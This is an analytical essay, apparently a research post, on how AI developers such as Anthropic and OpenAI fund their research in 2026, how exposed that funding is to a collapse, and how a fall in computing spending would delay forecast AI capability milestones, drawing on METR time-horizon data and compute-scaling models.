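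| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | $ billion | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 100% |
| Serving customers | 2.4 | 15% |
| R&D | 9.7 | 60% |
| Other costs | 4.8 | 30% |
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 4% |

Revenue and the operating loss come from *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026), and "other costs" is the remainder. The cost of serving customers comes from *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's whole R&D budget, as the trade magazine R&D World treats it. Kahn describes it as computing for research, but Anthropic's entire computing bill was only $8.9 billion. R&D World ranks the budget above those of Eli Lilly, Merck and Pfizer.

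After paying to serve its customers, Anthropic had $13.9 billion left, about $4 billion more than its research cost. By this measure, it nearly meets the first premise, that revenue covers the research.

### Why its research is not yet self-funding

A quarterly operating loss doesn't include what a company has promised to spend later. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) lists another $150–175 billion of estimated payments outside that total. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that about $448 billion of the $895 billion falls before the end of 2030. That averages $105 billion a year, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate.

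Anthropic's customers have promised it much less. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It has been offering discounts to customers who agree to spend a minimum amount over several years.

Anthropic therefore needs its revenue to keep growing, but quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% between the second and third quarters. If revenue stopped growing while computing cost $105 billion a year and other costs stayed near $22 billion, the company would be short by $59 billion a year. On 30 September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough for about two and a half years. Patience, an analyst who follows the industry, reports that the company's share listing in November raised another $81.3 billion. If Anthropic received all of that, it could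 last almost four years, and somewhat longer if payments start low and rise. Managers would probably cut research well before the money ran out.

Anthropic would need $127 billion a year to cover those costs, a little less than double its current revenue. At the third quarter's pace of growth, it would reach that in about five months.

Anthropic's accounts also leave out most of the upfront cost of the equipment it uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies. If a cloud company borrows $10 billion to build a data centre and rents it to a developer for $2.5 billion a year, the developer's accounts show only the rent. Even if the developer broke even in the first year, its research would still have depended on the $10 billion loan. Some of the external finance behind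 AI research therefore appears in the accounts of the developers' suppliers.

### OpenAI's dependence on investors

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The loss fell from $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third.

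OpenAI could not break even by cutting research alone. It planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and in 2025 it split its computing roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers. If that split holds in 2026, research computing costs a little over $6 billion a quarter, and cancelling all of it would close less than 60% of the third-quarter gap. OpenAI is in a worse position than the younger firm in the dot-com example, which could still pay for two-fifths of its research when investors stopped buying shares.

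OpenAI's investors have also had reason to doubt its sales figures. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at about $750 billion by September.

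### Technology firms with other profits

Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of advertising profits, so their laboratories could survive a fall in AI sales. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers used at the end of 2025, expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The estimates cover both research and serving customers, so they are only a rough guide to how much of the field each type of firm supports.

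| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 10% |

OpenAI and Anthropic together had 48% of the five labs' computing. If both had halved their research and the other three had changed nothing, the total would have fallen by about a quarter, which is too little to call a funding collapse. The estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, whose true figure could be from about 1.0 to 2.5 million.

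AI research is probably becoming more dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic. In the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), the analyst Dylan Patel expects the two companies to outbid everyone else for chips because they earn more from each one. If they came to do 80% of the research and both cut it by 65%, the total would fall by more than half, even if Google and Meta kept all their researchers.

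Large technology firms spend much more on equipment than their own laboratories need. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) put the biggest cloud companies' capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for the year. That total includes buildings and power for outside customers, so it greatly exceeds what the firms spend on research.

Even Google has announced plans to raise $80 billion in outside money for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Google may not want to finance so much building from its cash flow, but its research doesn't necessarily depend on investors. If it couldn't raise the money, it could build fewer data centres and keep its researchers, although they might have less computing power for experiments.

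### What a developer would cut first

Anthropic used a much larger share of its computing for research than OpenAI did. Serving customers accounted for $2.4 billion of its $8.9 billion computing bill, leaving about $6.5 billion, or 73%, most of it presumably for research. Within research, the final training run that produces a new model usually takes a minority of the computing. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reaches this conclusion partly by using figures from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the remaining research computing goes to work such as experiments at various scales.

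Experiments are also the easiest thing to cut, because a developer can stop one immediately without losing a sale that day. Anthropic took in almost seven dollars for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so it would keep the chips that serve them running for as long as it could.

Stopping an experiment saves money only if the developer can also give up the chips, and Anthropic can return some of them fairly quickly. It rents computing from SpaceX under two agreements that either side can end with 90 days' notice (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). At full delivery these cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. Anthropic's whole computing bill for the third quarter was only slightly more, at just under $10 billion (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Anthropic could be free of both agreements by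 the end of May 2027, but SpaceX could withdraw the computing just as quickly.

Anthropic must pay for much of its other computing even if it goes unused. If customers left, the company would still owe rent on the chips that had been serving them, and running experiments on those chips would cost little extra. Falling sales could therefore give researchers more computing, but only for as long as the company could pay the rent.

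### How much demand comes from other AI companies

AI developers' demand for cloud services and chips is derived demand, like the carriers' demand for Lucent's switches. OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and the five leading developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's research on the frontier laboratories' computing use. Anthropic had about two-thirds as much computing as OpenAI, so the two accounted for roughly a fifth of the world total. Their share has probably risen since then, because OpenAI's spending on computing has been tripling each year and Anthropic's quadrupling, while Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of world capacity at 2.6 times in a year.

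Some suppliers depend on these customers much more than the average supplier does. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic, made its first profit as a public company because of its AI business, Parekh reported in October.

Suppliers have also invested in the companies that buy from them. Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more, with $5 billion immediately and the rest as Anthropic reached milestones. Anthropic in turn promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Amazon's investments could pay for up to a third of those purchases. Anthropic's listing documents also show potential financing of $42 billion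 from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

These deals resemble Lucent's loans to telephone carriers, but Anthropic is a much better customer than the carriers that failed. Under that agreement it would pay Amazon an average of about $10 billion a year, and it earned more than that from its own customers in three months. The greater risk is that if AI sales disappointed, a supplier such as Amazon would sell less computing and its shares in Anthropic would also lose value.

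### How resilient the funding is

Rapidly growing use is the best reason to expect funding to last. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier, and many wanted more than it could supply. A survey that Patience cites found that usage limits had recently slowed or blocked work at 62% of companies using Claude.

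The best reply is that lenders and builders have already counted on further growth. A 47% rise in three months was a sharp slowdown for Anthropic, though it would be extraordinary for most companies. Its usage could keep rising and still not bring in enough to pay for the computing it has promised to rent until the 2040s.

Having several funders also helps protect the field. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic earn money in different ways, and one could fail without ruining the rest. But their finances are closely connected. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, rent it computing power, sell competing products and buy access to its models. A loss of confidence in Anthropic would affect all three, although their other profits would help them absorb it.

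Competition gives AI developers a reason to keep paying for research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's slower growth partly to a period when its models compared less well with competitors'. If that is right, customers switch to better models, and a developer that stopped improving its models would soon lose sales. Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up its own research.

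Competition also lowers prices. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and would have risen by about $6.0 billion without price cuts and discounts. These reduced the growth by about a tenth, so they did not yet seriously threaten its budget. They would matter more if use grew slowly, because a developer that halves its price must sell twice as much to earn the same revenue.

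Rivals may also copy improvements before the developer has earned back the cost of making them. In October 2026, the best model that anyone could download was 6–7 months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity skills, according to Epoch AI. A developer with such a short lead has to keep doing research, but may not earn much from each advance.

State interest provides weaker protection. Governments want AI for military and economic reasons and might support a failing developer. But American officials labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon had ended its contracts with the company by June, according to the news site Particle News. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47% in the following quarter, so its research budget evidently did not depend on the Pentagon.

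Governments would also find it hard to replace private money at its present scale. DARPA spent more than $1 billion on Strategic Computing over ten years, or perhaps $3 billion in today's money. Anthropic spent that much on R&D about every two months in the first half of 2026.

### Where lenders are already worried

Debt is the most obvious weakness, especially at smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Shares in three of them, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, fell by more than 30% in October. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 15% in November, as investors wanted a high return for the risk of not being repaid. Lambda, another such company, missed a lease deadline, so Anthropic may cancel their $34.9 billion contract. Up to $44.6 billion of Anthropic's arrangements with Nscale depends on financing that nobody has yet found.

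*The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) describes growing fear and exasperation among the industry's lenders. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) looks at Anthropic's expansion and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. Both may be right, since lenders can refuse money to weak cloud companies while competing to finance projects for Anthropic. Patience reports that Nvidia will now support small cloud companies only once they have their own financing and working capacity.

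If a cloud company went bankrupt, a new owner could buy its chips cheaply and rent them out for less, which would help researchers whose employers still had money. The damage to research would be greater if its lender's losses made investors abandon the whole industry, because OpenAI needs new money every quarter. Unfinished data centres would also hurt Anthropic, which is counting on them to replace its expensive short-term computing.

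### Research that stops for other reasons

Even if AI developers still had plenty of money, a government could forbid some AI research, or developers could stop it for safety reasons. Research spending might then fall by half or more for several years, and revenue could not prevent it. To recover from a ban, researchers would need permission to resume their work rather than the new funders they need after a financial collapse.

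Anthropic has discussed both kinds of halt. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to be able to block AI systems they consider too dangerous. In November the company warned investors that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger extra safety rules. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic does not intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

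A legal or voluntary halt could still cause a financial crisis. On the day in June when Amodei repeated his argument for government powers, a group including Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom announced a plan to raise about $35 billion for Anthropic's computing, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). Lenders expect Anthropic to keep paying rent, which a long ban could make harder by slowing its growth. Large fixed payments give a developer a financial reason to resist a halt. Anthropic has some legal room to accept one anyway because it is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people its conduct affects.

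### Scoring AI on the six features

The table below scores AI developers in the same way as the six historical episodes.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal finance | Partly | No | Yes ? |
| Final users | Yes ? | Yes ? | Yes ? |
| Improvement sells | Yes | Yes | Partly ? |
| Gains kept | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Low debt | No | No | Partly ? |
| Public funding | No | No | No |

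"Final users" is uncertain because sales figures don't separate customers who have built AI into their work from those running trials or spending venture capital. Google and Meta score "Partly" on improvement because they would keep most of their advertising customers for some time even if their models fell behind. The debt scores for Anthropic and OpenAI take into account computing payments that the companies cannot easily postpone.

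Like semiconductor companies, AI developers need to keep improving their products, which gives them a reason to fund research. Google also has profits to pay for it, as Intel did in 2001. Anthropic could become profitable too if its revenue grows faster than its computing bills, but OpenAI has the same reason to fund research without the profits.

The resemblance to telecom is strongest among suppliers, which are borrowing to build capacity for customers whose growth may slow. Some are also helping those customers pay. Anthropic and OpenAI share part of that risk because they have promised to rent the capacity for years. If demand falls short, they will be more like the telecom carriers, which kept their subscribers but could not afford the networks they had built, than like Lucent, which lost its orders.

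Of the earlier cases, expert systems had the customers least like those of AI companies in 2026. By September 2026, about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million with Anthropic over the previous year, far more than a company would normally spend on a trial. Investors' expectations are similar, however. Like Teknowledge, OpenAI has made plans that depend on a market much larger than the present one.

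## How a fall in funding would change AI timelines

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A fall in funding would delay that date only indirectly, because money pays for chips, some of which researchers use to develop better models. Chips already in use would keep running, so a cut might have little effect for a year or two. After that, it would delay distant milestones much more than near ones. The size of the delay depends largely on whether AI systems can do enough research themselves to make up for a shortage of computing.

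### From money to better models

*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Edelman and Ho, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates how long a company must wait for more computing power after deciding to pay for it.

| How the company gets more computing | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million–$1 billion | about 6 months |
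| Building a data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These waits also delay the effect of a cut, because a data centre that a company started two years ago can still open after investors stop paying for new ones. The writer Benjamin Todd argued, in a discussion of his post about a possible crash in AI shares, that past investment has already "baked in" much of the growth in computing, so a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect. By then, further advances might have attracted new money.

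Todd was replying to a reader who thought a burst bubble would slow AI much more than the dot-com bust slowed the internet, because AI progress depends on exponential growth in investment. By contrast, the reader argued, a crash would have done little to the iPhone's development, because Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it. After Todd's reply, the reader thought it less likely that falling investment and slower progress would reinforce each other.

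Todd's guess of two years is reasonable for the field as a whole, but a single developer could lose computing power much sooner, since some rental agreements, such as Anthropic's with SpaceX, can end at short notice. Todd notes that debt now funds more of the investment than when he wrote his post, so some unfinished data centres might never open. A crash would therefore take years to slow research if it only stopped new construction, but it could slow research within months if developers couldn't pay their rent for computing power.

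### Slower growth without a crash

Edelman and Ho argue that these waits will slow AI even if investors stay confident. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because they don't know what it would earn. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, see how well the resulting products sell, and then decide on the next one. Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait, so these decisions come further apart each time. In 2025 OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expected longer waits to delay this until around 2035.

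Edelman and Ho accept that companies can sometimes build data centres faster than the usual year or two. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a company can apply for permits before it has the money. Investors have also been less cautious so far than the argument assumes. Edelman and Ho put OpenAI's yearly spending on computing at about $13 billion in mid-2025, and the company planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Construction times would still matter after a crash, because a company that started building again would get little new computing for the first year or two.

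### A model of computing and ability

To estimate how much slower growth in computing would delay AI progress, a forecaster needs a measure of AI ability. The usual one is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the system should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

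From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Computing also grew exponentially over those years, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect the two trends as follows:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. If a new method gets the same result from half the computing, efficiency has doubled. The product is called effective compute.
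2. Developers improve efficiency by running experiments, so the pace of improvement depends on experimental compute. Improvements also become harder to find as efficiency rises.
3. Efficiency can therefore keep growing at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing too.
4. If developers divide their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both parts grow at the same rate.
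5. Time horizons and research compute have each grown at a steady rate. In this model, that is possible only if a 1% rise in effective compute always raises the time horizon by the same percentage.

In symbols, the yearly gain in efficiency, *A*, is proportional to *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where *E* is experimental compute. Dividing by *A* gives efficiency's growth rate, which is proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. This rate is steady only if *A*^β grows as fast as *E*^λ, so efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. Combining the steps gives:

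growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from a 1% increase in effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, and they use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI.

Rounding these to 0.5 and 1 makes the result easier to see. If research compute quadruples in a year, efficiency also quadruples, so effective compute grows 16-fold and the time horizon grows by the square root of 16, or fourfold. If research compute only doubles, efficiency doubles, effective compute quadruples and the time horizon doubles. Since a quadrupling is two doublings, doubling in a year is half the growth rate of quadrupling. Halving the growth rate of research compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

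### How well the evidence supports it

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute, so algorithmic efficiency is almost constant within a family. If the model is right, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope.

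After allowing for each group's different starting level, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation in the 30 data points (an R² of 0.906). The points levelled off at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its small and large models on the same amount of text, which uses extra computing inefficiently. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

The test covers only the link from training compute to ability. It can't show whether experimental compute determines how fast efficiency improves, which matters just as much if a developer cuts its experiments. Some levelling off remained after the adjustment, and a curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better (R² of 0.972).

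Whitfill and colleagues based their projection on OpenAI's own forecast of its spending on computing, in which growth slows from about 2028. They assumed that computing per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. In this projection, AI becomes able to do tasks that take a person one month at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay grows to seven years because AI reaches that standard later, so more of the progress has to happen after growth slows. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays further, and even for one-week tasks the delay would grow from two years to seven. OpenAI was forecasting slower growth rather than a crash, so a funding collapse could cause longer delays than these.

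### Two smaller budgets

The example below uses the rounded figures and starts from a time horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. Computing has been quadrupling every year, partly because chips provide 41% more computing per dollar each year. In the second row, the growth rate of computing halves. In the third, the developer spends the same amount every year, so its computing grows only because chips improve.

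| | Yearly growth in computing | Time horizon doubles every | Time to one-month tasks (160 hours) | Time to eight-month tasks (1,280 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 4× | 6 months | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| Growth rate halves | 2× | 12 months | 2 years | 5 years |
| Spending stays flat | 1.41× | 24 months | 4 years | 10 years |

Flat spending would delay AI's ability to complete eight-month tasks by seven and a half years, because rising budgets had supplied three-quarters of the growth in computing. If a funding collapse halved the budget and then left it flat, the delay would grow by as much as two years, because better chips would need that long to make up for the lost half.

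These delays assume that growth in computing slows immediately. If computing kept growing at the old rate for two years because of chips already on order, as Todd suggests it might, AI that can do one-month tasks would arrive on time even with flat spending. AI that can do eight-month tasks would arrive in four years, only a year and a half late. The lag before a cut takes effect can therefore matter as much as its size.

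### Why recent progress beat the projection

AI has since improved faster than even the projection that assumed no slowdown in spending. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with every 197 days over the whole period. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, the best models would complete one-month tasks in mid-2027, two years earlier than Whitfill and colleagues projected from the old trend and six years earlier than they projected with slower spending.

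This is a problem for the Whitfill model as well as for its dates. The time horizon's doubling time is 3.6 months instead of seven, so its growth rate has roughly doubled. If the old ratio still held, the growth rate of computing would have doubled too. Computing that used to grow about fourfold a year would now grow about 15-fold, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's computing is growing anywhere near that fast.

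The acceleration may have come from a gain that developers can't repeat. Epoch AI dates it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Developers also began to use much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that an unusual jump in training compute might explain the large improvement in Anthropic's Mythos model. If these explanations are right, the old ratio may return.

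The exact time horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current pace, such an error would move the date of a milestone by about four months. A steady doubling time also does not necessarily mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase.

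Ordinary work is harder for AI than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with figures for AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's. If the OpenAI ratio also held for longer tasks, a one-month time horizon on METR's scale would mean about five hours of real work at OpenAI. A fall in funding could therefore come after AI reached one-month tasks in METR's tests but long before it could do a month of a researcher's work.

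### Whether AI labour can replace computing

AI may also be improving faster because it now does some of the research. The Whitfill model leaves this out because it assumes that computing is the only limit on finding better methods. That assumption, which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge is contestable, rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips.

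In a version of the model that includes human researchers, halving the growth rate of computing cut the time horizon's growth rate by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year. AI labour could grow much faster, and if total research labour quadrupled every year along with computing, the same formula would give a cut of about a third.

The best evidence on AI labour comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many tests, with a 95% confidence interval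 of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, and different methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted that analysis too. The public evidence makes an acceleration likely, but outsiders can't check how much of it came from AI.

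If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that part of the progress comes from larger training runs, so efficiency would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Efficiency gains depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to work about four to nine times as fast. Cotra thinks the current figure may be nearer ten, because improvements get harder to find.

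Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, reached a lower estimate in July. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, this increase would multiply total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because AI may write code that is longer than necessary or of little use.

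Kwa also uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, for how labour and computing combine:

speed of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If a fall in funding halved a laboratory's research compute and its labour stayed the same, its research would run at 73% of its former speed. The laboratory would need 76% more labour to return to full speed, and better AI might provide that. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8. But their task was to make one training program run faster, and few research tasks have such a clear measure of success.

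The formula probably understates the effect of large cuts. It implies that a laboratory could lose 90% of its computing and still work as fast as before if it had 6.6 times as much labour. But researchers with a tenth of their chips could not test most of their ideas, however quickly they came up with them. AI labour also runs on chips, so the laboratory would have to divide its remaining computing between experiments and the AI systems that design them.

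In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that a roughly twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that compute limits progress. He still thinks compute could become the limit later. Some methods may work only in very large training runs, so developers might not discover them while training compute stayed flat.

The evidence suggests that labour makes some difference, but it comes from a year in which Anthropic's computing grew about fourfold. Nobody has yet seen how well AI-assisted researchers work when their computing stops growing. AI systems may also still depend on people for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. A laboratory that dismissed its researchers to save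 money could therefore lose judgement that AI can't yet replace.

### Adding a collapse to a forecast

A small yearly risk of a funding collapse adds up over a long forecast. If the risk is 10% every year, the chance of at least one collapse is 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³) and 65% over ten.

| Yearly chance of a collapse | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% |
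| 10% | 27% | 65% |

The 10% is an illustration, and real estimates may be much lower. Grunewald estimates a 5% chance that AI investment will halve by 2030, or less than 1% a year.

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to reach some milestone in three years if funding lasts. If the risk of a funding collapse is 10% a year, there is a 27% chance that a collapse comes first, but the most likely date is still three years away. If the forecaster expects the milestone in ten years, a collapse will probably come first, so the central estimate should be later.

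The lag before a cut takes effect widens the difference. If a collapse has no effect for two years, a milestone three years away can be delayed only by a collapse in the first year, which has a 10% chance of happening. A milestone ten years away can be delayed by a collapse in any of the first eight years, and the chance of that is 57%. For very short timelines, the risk almost disappears. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. In that case, developers would already have most of the chips they needed.

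A forecaster should also avoid counting the same risk twice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as plausible that AI progress to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. A forecaster who has already moved their timeline back to allow for a slowdown should add only the risk of a funding collapse that the earlier adjustment didn't cover.

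### When a collapse is evidence about the technology

Investors are more likely to leave if AI progress disappoints them, but the calculation so far assumes that a collapse is equally likely whether AI is progressing well or badly.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the technology is strong and will reach the milestone in three years, and a 40% chance that it is weak and will need ten. The yearly risk of a collapse is 4% if the technology is strong and 19% if it is weak, which still averages 10%. The chance of a collapse within three years is then only 12% if the technology is strong, compared with 27% at a yearly risk of 10%. The chance of a collapse within ten years is 88% if the technology is weak. Most collapses therefore happen when the milestone was far off anyway, so the simple calculation overstates the risk to short timelines.

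A collapse in the first year would also raise the forecaster's estimate of the chance that the technology is weak from 40% to 76%. The average wait would rise from 5.8 to 8.3 years, not counting any delay from the lost money.

The forecaster should make this second change only if the collapse had something to do with the technology. If higher interest rates would have caused it however well AI was working, the odds would stay at 60 to 40 and the forecaster would adjust only for the delay. The telecom slump mostly had causes other than the technology, since network use kept growing, while expert systems declined partly because people lost confidence in the method. In an AI bust, the most useful evidence would be whether models had stopped improving, or customers had begun to leave, before investors pulled out. The same reasoning applies to booms, so a forecaster who lengthens timelines when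 investors leave should be willing to shorten them when investors arrive.

### Whether investors would demand products instead

Funding can also affect timelines by changing what researchers work on. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a reply to a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress called *AI 2027*, argues that a fall in share prices would push AI developers to make money sooner. Investors would want products such as customer-service agents, which need different skills from AI research. An AI system better than people at AI research would earn little until it led to something much more powerful, so developers would struggle to justify the cost.

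According to one reply to the article, developers probably had few ways to earn more that they were not already trying, and the easiest way to improve profits would be to cut research spending, which would slow progress without changing its direction. According to another, Google had reached or shared the lead in AI while making large profits, so investors need not force a choice between products and advanced research.

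By late 2026, there is another reason to think that pressure to sell products might slow AI progress less than the article expected. Software is both a major use of AI and a large part of AI research, so a developer that improves its coding model to win customers also gives its own researchers a better tool, as the growth in Anthropic's code output suggests. But choosing which research directions to pursue is a different skill, and work on a coding product may do little to improve it. If developers cut the experiments that would teach models this skill, AI could keep getting better at writing software while people still had to decide what research it should do.
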